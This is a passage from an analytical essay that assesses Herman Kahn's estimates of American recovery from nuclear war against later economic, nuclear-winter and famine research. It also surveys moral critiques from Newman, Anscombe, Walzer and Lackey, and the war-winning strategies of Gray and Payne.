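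OTA gave no date for recovery after a large attack, because whether it would happen at all seemed "beyond calculation". The government's own analysts had not yet even properly formulated the problem of national recovery, according to the summary of their work that OTA published.

### What the optimistic models left out

Other researchers did estimate how long recovery would take. *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025), a review from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear danger, counts more than 30 studies of the economic effects of nuclear war from the 1950s to the 1980s. Most concluded that the economy would recover. In one model from 1973, American output returned to 80 percent of its pre-war level within nine years of a 500-megaton attack. These forecasts left out several of the factors most likely to prevent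 recovery.

Military planners usually counted only damage from blast, because fires depend on weather and building materials and are hard to predict. Counting only blast was a reasonable way to make sure of destroying a target, but a poor way to estimate deaths. *Cold War estimates of deaths in nuclear conflict* (Burr, 2023) describes an official 1969 study that projected scores of millions of deaths on each side. According to the study itself, these numbers were too low because they left out radiation and mass fires.

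The omission mattered more as bombs grew larger. *Nuclear Crash* (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, 1987), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains why. Analysts commonly used a rule drawn from Hiroshima, which assumed that everyone died within the area where blast pressure exceeded five pounds per square inch, enough to destroy most houses, and that everyone outside it survived. But heat increases faster than blast as bombs get larger. A 550-kiloton weapon, typical of Soviet missiles in the 1980s, would produce that pressure out to 3.6 miles, over about 40 square miles. Its heat could start fires out to about 6 miles, over some 100 square miles. If those fires merged, people far enough away to have a good chance of surviving the blast might still have to travel more than 3 miles to escape, compared with less than half a mile at Hiroshima.

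Another omission was how industries depend on one another. Sastry and colleagues at MIT argued that the 1973 model was bound to show recovery because its designers had built it to reproduce steady peacetime growth, so growth resumed almost immediately after any attack. The MIT researchers instead adapted a model commissioned by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, in which officials, managers and consumers react to shortages and the economy can stay out of balance for years. They simulated an attack on ports, refineries and fuel stores that used only 1 to 2 percent of the Soviet arsenal. Without fuel, transport and much of industry stopped. Most Americans could starve within months, and the survivors might live at near-medieval levels for decades.

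That result is easy to overstate, because the MIT researchers were looking for the smallest attack that would wreck the economy and chose the targets most likely to do so. They called their findings suggestive rather than definitive. OTA had considered a smaller attack that would destroy 64 percent of the country's refining capacity, and judged that recovery would be possible, although the damage and social dislocation could be immense. Both estimates depend on how well Americans would find substitutes for missing fuel, which nobody could predict. Still, the MIT work shows that the early models had assumed recovery without demonstrating it.

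Stoutland and colleagues found that most of the models also assumed working government after the war, including courts, property rights and markets, the conditions on which Hirshleifer's optimism depended. In a 1982 paper the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argued that strategic planners had greatly understated the damage to society. It predicted that borrowers would default, employers would be unable to pay wages, and banks would lose the records of who owned what. According to Stoutland and colleagues, Cato estimated that recovery would take perhaps 40 or 50 years, if it was possible at all. Kahn's own table gave a similar figure, 50 years for a country with 80 million dead, so the main disagreement was over whether recovery would happen, not how long it would take.

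Nobody has comprehensively updated this work for an economy that depends on computer networks and global supply chains. In NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (October 2026), Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security, argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and trade far from any explosion. A modern country has more wealth to rebuild with than America had in 1960, but it keeps smaller stocks and relies more on distant suppliers.

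### Smoke and famine

None of the early forecasts allowed for a change in the climate. In 1983 the astrophysicist Carl Sagan and four colleagues proposed that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". Burning cities would send up huge amounts of soot. Rain would wash most of the soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but a very intense fire could push soot into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. There it would absorb sunlight, warm the air around it and rise further, and could stay up for years. Winds would spread it around the world, making the ground below darker and colder, and crops would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

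Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that larger studies later in the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing but supported the general conclusion. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, became Sagan's best-known opponent. He argued that there were too many uncertainties to know whether a war would cool the climate, though he did not deny that it might.

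The dispute is mostly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Scientists broadly agree that a large amount there would cool the world, but they disagree about whether modern cities would burn fiercely enough to send that much up. Researchers estimate the amount by multiplying the area burned, the fuel per square mile, the share of the fuel that burns, the soot given off per ton burned, and the share of the soot that rises high enough. If each of these five numbers could be half or twice the best estimate, the result could be up to 32 times too high or too low.

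Ross points out that university scientists have mostly found severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted them, and he thinks the laboratories' interests help explain the difference. Those interests are a good reason to check the laboratory scientists' assumptions about smoke, but they do not show that the assumptions are wrong. Ross acknowledges that many of the university scientists also had political aims.

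In 2022 an international team of climate, crop and fisheries scientists estimated how many people would starve. They assumed various amounts of soot, simulated the effect on harvests and fishing, and calculated how many people each country could feed. The table shows three of their scenarios.

| Weapons exploded on cities | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food two years later |
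|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two represent wars between India and Pakistan. The last represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, and it is the source of the widely quoted estimate that more than 5 billion people could die. In that scenario, the calories the world gets from crops would fall by about 90 percent after three or four years.

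Much of the death toll depends on what people do. The researchers assumed that countries would stop trading food and would feed half of their livestock grain to people. If the whole world shared its food equally, wasted none and gave all the grain to people, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Their figures also depend on disputed claims about smoke. They cited recent forest fires in Canada and Australia as evidence that soot rises, and smoke from those fires did reach the stratosphere and circle the world. But even the largest of those fires sent up only about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in their smallest scenario.

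Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review the evidence. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), sets out four plausible wars, from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the 5-billion estimate. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out fallout, and did not estimate deaths. It found especially large gaps in knowledge about how cities burn and how societies react. It concluded that the uncertainties compound at each step, preventing any precise forecast.

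The research has not advanced much since. Brian Toon, one of Sagan's co-authors in 1983, lectured at Stanford in October 2026. In the abstract, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), he noted that estimates of deaths range from none to the entire population of the Earth, and complained that no federal agency had started the research the Academies had recommended. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) notes that a United Nations scientific panel is preparing its own assessment, which Ross expects in 2027. Ozone loss may add to the harm from cooling by exposing survivors and their crops to more ultraviolet light. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports new simulations in which a small war in the tropics damages the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

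If the larger smoke estimates are even roughly right, they undermine Kahn's method as well as his numbers. His table made recovery depend on how many Americans died in the attack, a number that shelters and a first strike could reduce. But smoke from Soviet cities would also cool American farmland, which Kahn could not have known in 1960. Under the 1961 war plan, the United States would have exploded thousands of weapons on the Soviet Union and China, so Americans might have starved even if no Soviet bomb had reached them.

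### Extinction

Kahn had complained that the public wrongly expected a nuclear war to kill everyone. Some opponents of nuclear weapons came to agree with him on that point. In *Critique of nuclear extinction* (1982), Brian Martin, a peace researcher in Australia, found no convincing scientific argument that a nuclear war could end the human race. He estimated that a major war would kill 400 to 450 million people directly, mostly in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. Famine and epidemics might kill several hundred million more. That would leave about 4 billion people alive, most of them physically unharmed.

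Martin thought the exaggeration hurt the peace movement, because people who expect everyone to die have an excuse to do nothing and no reason to think about what governments might do afterwards. He feared the survivors would live under harsh emergency regimes preparing for the next war. He wrote that activists had left planners like Kahn with a near monopoly on thinking about nuclear war by calling it unthinkable.

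Martin wrote a year before Sagan's group published. He knew that smoke could block sunlight for a few months and cause widespread starvation, but he did not expect the smoke to last for years or to spread famine to countries outside the war. He now seems to have been much too confident in his figure of several hundred million deaths from famine and disease. His main conclusion has held up better. In the 2022 estimate, roughly a billion people would survive even the largest war, and the researchers found that Australia could still feed its population.

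Recent warnings are often vague about whether humanity would survive a nuclear war. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports on a commission of 37 experts, convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*, which put nuclear war near the top of a list of 17 threats to health. The headline refers to the end of humanity, but the article says "humanity as we know it", which could describe a world with billions of survivors. Nobody has shown that a nuclear war would cause extinction, or that it couldn't, and Jonathan Schell argued in 1982 that the possibility alone was enough to condemn the weapons.

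### What remains of Kahn's table

The rows of Kahn's table up to 20 million dead have the most support. An attack on nuclear forces falls in this range, and OTA expected the economy to recover from one, although it would take decades to replace the people killed. Several countries have survived comparable losses. But the claim of recovery holds only if the attacker spares cities and fuel supplies, the war stops there, and fires on both sides put little smoke into the stratosphere. Even then, there is no good evidence for Kahn's specific recovery times of one, two, five and ten years.

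Recovery also depends heavily on what the attacker destroys. Kahn allowed two years for recovery from the loss of about 5 million people. OTA's attack on refineries would kill about that many, but it would also leave the country without most of its fuel.

For the same reason, the row for 40 million dead could be right or badly wrong. Kahn's 40 million was 22 percent of the population. The official studies that OTA summarised put deaths at 14 to 27 percent for an attack aimed at all kinds of military targets but not at the economy. The country might well recover from such an attack. If the same number died in an attack that also destroyed its industry, Kahn's estimate of 20 years to recover would be little more than a guess.

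The evidence does not support the last two rows, for 80 million and 160 million dead. In the official studies, only attacks that included economic targets killed so many Americans, and OTA could not say whether the economy would recover at all from such an attack. Smoke from burning cities might then cause a famine that killed many of the survivors. A remnant of the country might rebuild within a century, but Kahn had no basis for giving a date.

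Researchers could settle some of these questions without a war. Toon suggests using satellites to measure how much there is to burn in cities, and burning building materials to see what kind of smoke they produce. No experiment can show whether farmers would give up their grain for a new currency, or whether people would obey whatever government survived. No one can know in advance how the war would end, either. OTA assumed it would stop after a single attack, but asked how much worse things would be if a few more weapons then destroyed the places where survivors had begun to rebuild.

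## Why did critics call this reasoning monstrous?

Many readers of *On Thermonuclear War* cared less about whether Herman Kahn's figures were right than whether anyone should have produced them. James R. Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, reviewed the book in the magazine in 1961. He called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and doubted that Kahn existed, since nobody could think or write like that. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005) quotes the review at length.

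Other readers drew different lessons from the same book. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) cited both Newman's charge of "bloodthirsty irrationality" and the view of the physicist Ralph Lapp, who classed Kahn as a disarmer. The critic Norman Podhoretz, quoted in Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005), said that to convince a sceptic that the balance of terror offered no security, he would recommend Kahn's works long before those of the pacifists. A reviewer in The Harvard Crimson had predicted in February 1961 that the book would probably anger its readers, and that what they were angry at would depend almost entirely on what they already thought.

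Newman's outrage combined several complaints. Kahn might have been wrong to write calmly about mass death, to trust his numbers, or to count mainly American lives. He might also have been wrong to think that any number could justify killing civilians or risking the lives of people who had no say. Only some of these complaints would still hold if every figure in his table were correct.

### Calm discussion of mass death

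Some critics believed that horror of nuclear war kept people safe, and they feared that Kahn was weakening it. His later book *On Escalation* described a ladder of 44 steps from ordinary cold-war friction to all-out war, with the evacuation of cities at step 17 and the limited use of nuclear weapons from about step 21. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote in 1965 that for most people the only guarantee against nuclear war was that they could not imagine it. On this view, Kahn had described so many small nuclear wars that nuclear war seemed ordinary, which made people less likely to resist it.

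Anatol Rapoport made a similar charge against strategists in general. He was an expert in game theory, the mathematical study of choices in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Rapoport accused strategists of deliberately trying to make war a normal event among civilised nations again, in a passage that another reviewer quoted in The New York Review of Books in 1970. He thought the intellectual polish of their work helped, because people admired tough-mindedness and took it for maturity.

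Kahn replied in *In Defense of Thinking* (1962), the opening of his second book. He began with Victorian England, where he said forced prostitution had lasted for years after other countries had largely ended it, partly because respectable people could not mention it. He argued that refusing to think about a danger can bring it nearer, though he agreed that people may do better not to think about something bad if thinking will not improve it.

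Kahn then compared himself to a surgeon. Nobody shows a surgeon photographs of the patient's wife and children during an operation, and nobody expects a surgical textbook to caption a picture "A particularly deplorable tumor". People want the surgeon to know that the patient is fragile, but not to be distracted. Kahn was tempted to answer critics who complained of the "icy rationality" of institutes like his by asking, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?"

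Kahn was more conciliatory towards William Lee Miller, a reviewer who had called the book amoral rather than immoral. In a letter published in October 1961, Kahn agreed that a technical approach was not enough at the moral level, and that people should not overcome their basic revulsion at weapons of mass destruction. But he said he had written for professionals, who would have found him less persuasive if he had kept expressing that revulsion. He also argued that moral judgement needed knowledge.

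This is a good answer to complaints about Kahn's tone, but a weaker one to the question of what calmness does to an audience. *Realpolitik as a Form of Madness*, an essay from the Canadian peace organisation Science for Peace, describes with disgust a revealing exercise from his lectures. Kahn would ask people what the United States should do if a single hydrogen bomb fell on New York without warning. In the early days, most said it should wipe out the Soviet Union. Some years later, audiences first asked whether the bomb was an accident. When Kahn told them it was a deliberate message, they discussed a measured reply. They thought destroying Moscow would be too much, since it was a capital and New York was not, but that Leningrad, or Leningrad and Kiev, might be fair.

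Kahn's exercise gives some support to both sides. The earlier audiences would have killed perhaps a hundred million people over what might have been a mistake. The later audiences, whose reasoning the essayist presents as bizarre, had at least learned to check first. But they had also learned to discuss destroying Leningrad as equal retaliation, and a government that thinks it can trade cities may be more willing to enter a crisis that forces it to.

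The 1965 reviewer also cited a newspaper report in which Kahn said that the United States could do almost anything it wanted in Vietnam, even bomb China, and that public opinion was what held it back. If so, the public's horror was restraining the government, and making nuclear war more familiar could weaken that restraint. Kahn replied that governments would take part in such contests anyway and had better understand the risks. The reviewer thought this "not such a bad" answer. It also fits the history of 1961, by which time officers working in secret had drawn up SIOP-62 without any public discussion to harden them. Nobody has measured whether books like Kahn's made war more or less likely. Even if they made it more likely, that would be a reason to publish less or write differently, and would not affect whether the calculations were sound.

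The best-known attack on Kahn was Stanley Kubrick's comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which a deranged American commander sends nuclear bombers against the Soviet Union, which turns out to have built a Doomsday Machine. Kubrick had met Kahn, and he took lines word for word from Kahn's book. Kahn liked the film and jokingly asked whether he was owed a royalty. A writer for the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded, complained that Kubrick had "wrenched" the machine out of context. The complaint was fair, since Kahn had invented the machine in order to reject it.

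The film works better as criticism of deterrence than as criticism of Kahn, because its catastrophe starts with an officer everyone had trusted. The economist Jean Drèze starts from the film in *Strategic Thinking and the Nuclear Garden Path* (2025), written just after fighting between India and Pakistan, to question the safety that deterrence seems to offer. Kahn had offered a partial answer, writing that an engineer can use rational methods to design a safe lunatic asylum even though the inmates are irrational. But deterrence relies on the officers and politicians whose judgement might fail, while the engineer does not need the inmates to work the locks.

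### Guesses presented as figures

Kahn complained in 1962 that his critics rarely attacked his methods, although the difficulty of the subject gave them many opportunities to do so. The political scientist Philip Green did attack them in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (1964), where he examined the RAND study behind Kahn's book and concluded that its science was "spurious".

RAND compared military policies by putting numbers on their costs and results, a method it called systems analysis. Green objected that a study of civil defence in a nuclear war had nothing to observe, since neither had ever existed. Kahn's estimates of the deaths from a likely attack ranged from 2 to 90 million, and he rarely gave the same figure twice. He cited few scholarly authorities, and other researchers could not repeat his analysis because they could see no principle behind his choice of data from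 one case to the next. Green wrote that "one can prove anything" with such material.

OTA's official ranges were just as wide 15 years later, so the width of the range is not a fault in itself. Green made a stronger criticism when he asked why Kahn chose one figure within the range rather than another. Alan Shuttleworth made the point with an exaggerated example in *Closed System*. He agreed that enough civil defence could keep a nuclear war from being totally devastating, because if everyone moved to the moon, people could fight one on earth with very few casualties. The argument was entirely about degree, and Shuttleworth thought Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions on that question.

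Kahn's defenders answer that he admitted all this. The Washington Examiner's reviewer calls him a model of intellectual integrity because he always exposed the gaps in his own work, and Kahn did tell Congress that he had no faith in the estimate of rebuilding time. Green found this candour more damning than reassuring. He quoted Kahn's admission that his team had never studied the combined effects of an attack, and asked what use a method was if it left out what it was supposed to study.

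Readers also remember numbers better than the warnings around them. The 1970 reviewer in The New York Review of Books noticed this danger in game theory, which turns rough guesses into exact figures. Someone who remembered from Kahn's table that 20 million dead meant ten years of rebuilding would probably forget that nobody had calculated it.

Green's better argument was that Kahn had fixed his analysis at one stage of the arms race, when a systems analysis was supposed to trace how each side would respond to the other. If the United States became able to win by striking first and the Soviet Union could not match it, the logical Soviet response would be some new weapon powerful enough to restore the threat, which would also defeat any shelter programme. The Science for Peace essay compares this kind of mistake to taking a road because a traffic report says it is clear, which works unless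 all the other drivers have heard the same report. Kahn knew that the Soviet Union could build shelters too, but his estimates of lives saved did not allow for bigger or better Soviet weapons built in response.

Green also noted that Kahn had not analysed disarmament or surrender. They received "only Kahn's contempt", although surrender was surely one simple way to survive. Green worried that policies with an expert's numbers attached would crowd out the others, and that the public would mistake a political preference for a finding.

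These objections are to the analysis itself, and they are the most damaging ones to Kahn's recovery times. They do not show that his critics were right to expect annihilation, because uncertainty about recovery is not evidence of that. A government still has to decide whether to buy radiation meters despite the uncertainty.

### Whose deaths Kahn counted

Strategists often compared a nuclear crisis to Chicken, a game in which two teenagers drive straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. Simpson (2018), in *Game Theory and Peace Research*, describes the version Rapoport taught his students, in which the drivers were called Sam and Ivan and each result had invented scores.

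| | Ivan swerves | Ivan drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Sam swerves | Sam +1, Ivan +1 | Sam −10, Ivan +10 |
| Sam drives on | Sam +10, Ivan −10 | Sam −100, Ivan −100 |

If Sam compares only the worst outcome of each choice, he swerves, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. Ivan reasons the same way. But if Sam can convince Ivan that Sam will not swerve, Ivan has to swerve, and Sam gains 10. Rapoport attributed to Kahn the advice that Sam should tear off his steering wheel and throw it away where Ivan can see. But Ivan may do the same, as Kahn recognised.

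Rapoport complained that the game risked "practically everyone else's" lives as well as the drivers'. The table scores outcomes only for Sam and Ivan, so a strategist can solve the game perfectly without ever considering the rest of the world.

Kahn's table of post-war states has the same gap, since it lists only American dead. Suppose a war killed 20 million Americans, the toll to which his shelters might have limited it. If the United States had carried out its 1961 war plan in full, the war would also have killed about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, by Burr's estimates. Americans would then have been fewer than one in ten of the dead in those three countries, and a smaller share still if deaths in the rest of Europe were counted.

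A government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, but that doesn't make foreign lives worthless. Even if one American death counted as much as ten foreign ones, the 212 million Soviet and Chinese dead would slightly outweigh the 20 million Americans. Many of the dead would already have been living under communist rule, so the war could hardly have been fought to save them from it.

Kahn had a partial excuse for counting only American deaths, since the table was about whether the United States would recover. He also did not ignore the rest of the world completely. One of the questions he listed in 1962 was whether Americans were willing to say that risking half a billion or a billion people was acceptable but risking three billion was not. But a national death toll is not enough to decide whether a war would be worth fighting, and readers who used it that way left out most of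 the victims.

Rapoport went further and accused the strategists of treating the Cold War as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. This was unfair to most of them. Green, himself a critic of the strategists, wrote that every writer in the field accepted that both sides could lose a war and both could gain from peace, and Kahn told Miller that he had used no formal game theory in his book. Strategists could leave out foreigners without thinking in zero-sum terms, and an analyst can correct that omission by adding the missing people and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

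### Killing the innocent

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe would not have thought the calculation any better if it had included the missing people. In 1956 she opposed Oxford University's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In her pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree* she argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. By innocent people she meant those who were neither fighting nor supplying fighters with the means to fight. Truman's defenders said the bombs had saved many lives by ending the war, but Anscombe replied that the killing was still murder.

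Her rule permits some acts that kill civilians. Catholic moral theology, on which she drew, distinguishes intended deaths from deaths that are foreseen but not intended. An air force may bomb a missile base knowing that fallout will kill some people nearby, if the harm is not out of proportion to the military purpose. But it may not bomb a city to break the enemy's will by killing the people who live there, because their deaths are then the means, and the act is wrong regardless of how many die.

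The 1961 article *Morals and Nuclear War* explains why this rule had become so inconvenient. Killing civilians had once been an inefficient way to stop an army, so in theory a commander who followed the rule also made the best use of his forces. Modern weapons made it possible to defeat an army by killing the people behind it, so obeying the rule could now mean losing.

Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian and contributor to *The Moral Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons* (Murray, Hartt and colleagues, 1961), tried to reconcile the rule with nuclear defence through counterforce, which meant aiming only at military forces so that civilian deaths would be unintended. That argument could justify a plan like Kaysen's small first strike better than SIOP-62, whose targets included cities. But the Joint Chiefs expected many millions to die even if American bombers spared the cities. A planner who foresees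 so many deaths must still show that they are proportionate, even if they are unintended.

Threats are harder to judge than attacks. If it is wrong to destroy a city, it seems wrong to intend to destroy one, even if only in response to something the enemy may never do. A president could avoid that intention by bluffing, but he would also have to deceive the thousands of officers who must be ready to carry out the order, and they would really intend to do it.

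The American political theorist Michael Walzer looked for a way to accept nuclear threats as a deterrent, though he did not think that fighting a nuclear war could be just. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that a nation may break the rule against killing civilians only in a "supreme emergency", when it faces a danger both imminent and extraordinarily terrible. He thought that Britain had faced such a danger early in the war with Hitler, but not in the later years, when it did most of its bombing of German cities. In his view, nuclear weapons had made the emergency permanent. He thought that deterrence was a bad way of living with it but perhaps the only practical one for the time being, and that governments had a duty to look for another.

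Walzer's position is humane but not very stable. Kahn wanted to know what should happen if the threat failed to deter the Soviet Union. Walzer could approve of making the threat but had little guidance for a president in that situation. Some people on the left accepted that every choice would be morally compromised. The disarmament activist H. Stuart Hughes said that the best anyone could do was to choose "in the agony of conscience", convinced that whatever he did would be "in some sense wrong" (quoted in Wilson, *How to Think the Unthinkable*, 2005).

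Anscombe would have found even that too accommodating. She wrote in a 1958 essay that anyone who treats it as an open question whether to have an innocent person executed shows "a corrupt mind", and that she did not want to argue with him. If the same is true of destroying cities, then Newman was right about at least part of what Kahn was doing. Anyone who asks how many American deaths should stop a president from attacking has already assumed that the attack is permissible below some number.

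The usual reply is that a rule with no exceptions can require a government to accept any disaster. Many people who would never sacrifice one innocent person to save two would do it to save a million, and they may wonder why the rule should hold when the alternative is a conquest that kills more innocents. Anscombe's answer was that people are responsible for their own crimes, and a government is responsible first for the killing it chooses to do. How persuasive this answer is depends partly on how bad the conquest would be.

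However strong the prohibition is against attacks on cities, it doesn't apply to a large part of Kahn's work. Building fallout shelters and estimating how much contaminated milk a child can drink kill nobody. The objection applies to shelters only when a government buys them to make an unlawful threat more convincing, which was only one of Kahn's reasons for wanting them.

### Staking other people's lives

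The weak point in Kahn's comparison is that surgeons need their patients' consent and operate for their patients' benefit. Most of the people an American nuclear war would have killed had not agreed to it, and it would not have been fought for their benefit. Kahn came close to saying so in 1962, when he wrote of the risks that Americans were "thrusting on others". He meant this as a reason to prepare carefully, but it could also be a reason not to take the risks.

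The American philosopher Douglas Lackey developed the second thought in an article called *Immoral Risks* (1985). Three years earlier he had compared nuclear policies by the number of deaths expected from each. In 1985 he argued that nuclear deterrence, whatever the expected death toll, wrongs people in countries without nuclear weapons because it exposes them to a risk of death from a quarrel that is not theirs.

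This differs from Anscombe's objection. The United States did not intend to kill Brazilians or Indians in a war with the Soviet Union, and perhaps no bomb would have landed on them. Fallout could still have reached them, and later research on smoke suggests that famine might have killed far more of them than fallout. A person who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head wrongs him even if the gun does not fire. Likewise, the peaceful end of the Berlin crisis would not show that people in neutral countries had no complaint about it.

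Governments constantly impose risks on foreigners and could not function otherwise. Aircraft sometimes crash in other countries, and power stations send smoke across borders. We usually accept these risks because they are small, the people exposed to them get something in return, and somebody can compensate the victims. None of that is true of a nuclear war. A neutral country might have gained something if American strength also protected it from Soviet pressure, and some of its citizens might have thought the bargain a good one, but nobody had offered it to them.

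Kahn's best reply would have been that giving up the deterrent imposed risks too. If the United States had disarmed alone, West Germans and Norwegians would have faced Soviet power without protection, and they had not consented to that either. Nor had anyone consented to the risks the Soviet Union imposed. Once two armed rivals exist, every policy leaves third parties less safe than they would have been without the rivals. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore rule out every choice, including disarmament.

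That reply defeats an absolute version of the principle, but not a more modest one. A government that cannot avoid endangering outsiders should still prefer policies that endanger them less, and should need a much stronger reason to risk their lives than to risk those of its own voters. On this view, the answers Kahn collected from his acquaintances were irrelevant to most of the people at risk, because sixty million Americans might conceivably agree to die in defense of Europe but could not agree on behalf of people in India.

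Lackey's objection, unlike Anscombe's, gives people a moral reason to do the kind of research Newman found repellent. Nobody can say how large a risk the nuclear powers are imposing on India without estimating how far the smoke would spread and how many harvests would fail.

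## Did other strategists and governments accept such losses?

Like Kahn, other strategists and a few senior officials argued in public that a nuclear war could have a winner, or that the United States could recover from tens of millions of deaths. Secret American plans called for winning such a war. But a government can plan to win a war without being willing to accept the losses, and in crises American and Soviet leaders were much more cautious than these arguments and plans suggest.

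The idea of winning a nuclear war was older than Kahn's book. Paul Nitze, who had helped to shape American strategy under Truman, wrote in 1956 that one side could "win" such a war decisively if it came out much stronger than the other. Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* quotes his article, in which the victor gives the loser orders and organises whatever is left of the world. Because Nitze was comparing the two countries with each other after the war, a country could win by his definition and still be far worse off than if it had given way.

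Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, also compared death tolls in public. In the early 1960s he proposed that each side should attack the other's forces and spare its cities. His biographer Deborah Shapley, in *Promise and Power*, reports his claim that 25 million Americans would then die instead of 75 million, and that the lower figure was "preferable". McNamara was comparing one nuclear war with another, and did not say that 25 million deaths were preferable to losing Europe. Shapley writes that the Berlin and Cuban crises soon made such language politically unwise, because the public had begun to feel how horrible a nuclear war would be. Over the following years McNamara came to base official policy on assured destruction instead.

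### "Victory Is Possible"

Colin Gray and Keith Payne, who worked at Kahn's Hudson Institute, made the best-known later case for fighting a nuclear war to win. In *Victory is Possible* (1980), they argued that a nuclear war, unlike Armageddon, could end in many different ways. They complained that many senior officials thought nobody could survive one, and wrote that this belief had distorted American planning so badly that it was becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy.

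Their argument began with the old principle that a war needs a political aim. American plans threatened the Soviet Union with enormous damage, but nobody had explained how the damage would lead to a better peace. A year earlier, in the article *Nuclear strategy*, Gray had warned that a president without a war aim would have to surrender or keep fighting without a strategy.

In a longer report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, *Nuclear Strategy and National Style* (1981), Gray explained who would probably face this choice. He imagined a president who did nothing while Soviet armies won a conventional war in Western Europe or the Persian Gulf, because the Soviet reply to a large nuclear attack would cause 100 million or more American casualties. Gray called this self-deterrence, a familiar weakness of extended deterrence. He wrote that a strategy that could not limit American losses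 was either a bluff or "heroically irresponsible".

Gray and Payne therefore wanted the United States to plan to defeat the Soviet Union while keeping American losses low enough for the country to recover. They proposed destroying the Soviet state's means of control. Gray's 1981 list of targets included political leaders, party officials throughout the country, communications between Moscow and the provinces, and important parts of the KGB, the security police. He believed that Soviet leaders feared losing power more than losing citizens, so he thought a threat to their power was most likely to deter them. The United States would also fire missiles at Soviet nuclear forces.

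The last part of the plan was to protect Americans from the Soviet weapons that survived. Gray and Payne estimated that missile defences, air defences and civil defence, combined with attacks on Soviet forces, could limit American deaths to about 20 million. That was about 9 percent of the population in 1980, a loss they thought the country could recover from. Like Kahn, they expected this protection to make the president's threat believable.

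Readers have sometimes misremembered how many American deaths Gray and Payne would accept. Arms Control Wonk puts the number at up to 100 million. Gray's own limit was much lower, since he wrote in 1981 that the country could recover from 20 million deaths but not from 120 million. He cited Kahn's book for the general idea that catastrophes come in different sizes, but the official studies done since then offered little support for his position. OTA's lowest estimate for a large Soviet attack, with the cities evacuated, was that about a tenth of the population would die. To get deaths below that, Gray and Payne had to rely on defences that the United States did not have and that a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union largely prohibited.

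The attack on Soviet leaders was equally doubtful, as Gray admitted. The United States did not fully understand how the Soviet leadership controlled the country, even in peacetime, and did not know which targets were essential. A successful attack might leave nobody in Moscow to negotiate an end to the war, and the Soviet Union would retaliate if the attack failed. Ordinary Russians might rally to the state, because American targeting could not separate them from it very well. Gray called much of the talk in Washington about breaking the Soviet Union into regions "really fanciful".

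Gray also listed objections to the claim about casualties. Critics could say that deaths might vastly exceed the estimate, and that many people would find even 20 million politically and morally unacceptable. They could add that leaders on both sides would be terrified, and that no president would act more boldly because a study predicted "only" 20 million casualties. Gray answered that nobody could guarantee a limited war, but that a government should at least try to reduce the damage, even if it could only do so badly.

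That is a good reason to build shelters, but it doesn't solve the problem Gray set out to solve. If a president would refuse to risk 20 million deaths, reducing the toll to 20 million leaves him as self-deterred as before. Beres (1983), in *Victory Is Not Possible*, agreed that a country should fight with some post-war benefit in mind, but argued that a nuclear war could bring none. He also doubted that plans for fighting one would deter the Soviet Union any better than existing policy did.

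Gray later stopped using the figure. About ten years after the 1980 article, Adam Yarmolinsky, who had worked for McNamara at the Pentagon, reviewed Gray's next big book, *War, Peace, and Victory*. Yarmolinsky noted that its chapter on nuclear weapons no longer offered the "dubious consolation" of limiting American casualties to 20 million. Gray now wrote that the main purpose of nuclear weapons was to discourage the other side from using its own. Omitting the figure is not quite the same as withdrawing it, but Gray's case for American recovery had depended on it.

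### Plans to prevail

Payne claimed in a foreword to a collection of Gray's papers, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), that very few scholars had affected American policy as directly as Gray. Payne was Gray's co-author and so not a neutral judge, but the government did adopt part of what the two men wanted.

President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 in July 1980, the summer their article appeared. According to the missile officer Colonel Branch, it ordered American forces to become more flexible and able to destroy hardened targets, such as missile silos. Carter's secretary of defense, Harold Brown, said the aim was to convince Soviet leaders that they could not win a nuclear war even by their own standards. The United States would do this by threatening their armed forces and their political control.

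Gray compared Carter's directive to the work of a very bright undergraduate, good but incomplete. It included an attack much like the one he favoured, which he thought American forces would need most of a decade to be able to carry out. But it made no provision for protecting Americans, the part of Gray's strategy that was supposed to make the losses bearable.

Brown did not believe such losses could be bearable. He had overseen plans to deny the Soviet Union a victory, but evidently did not think they would bring the United States one either. After leaving office in 1981, he wrote that a nuclear war could kill more than 100 million people in each of the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe within half an hour, a catastrophe he called "not only indescribable but unimaginable".

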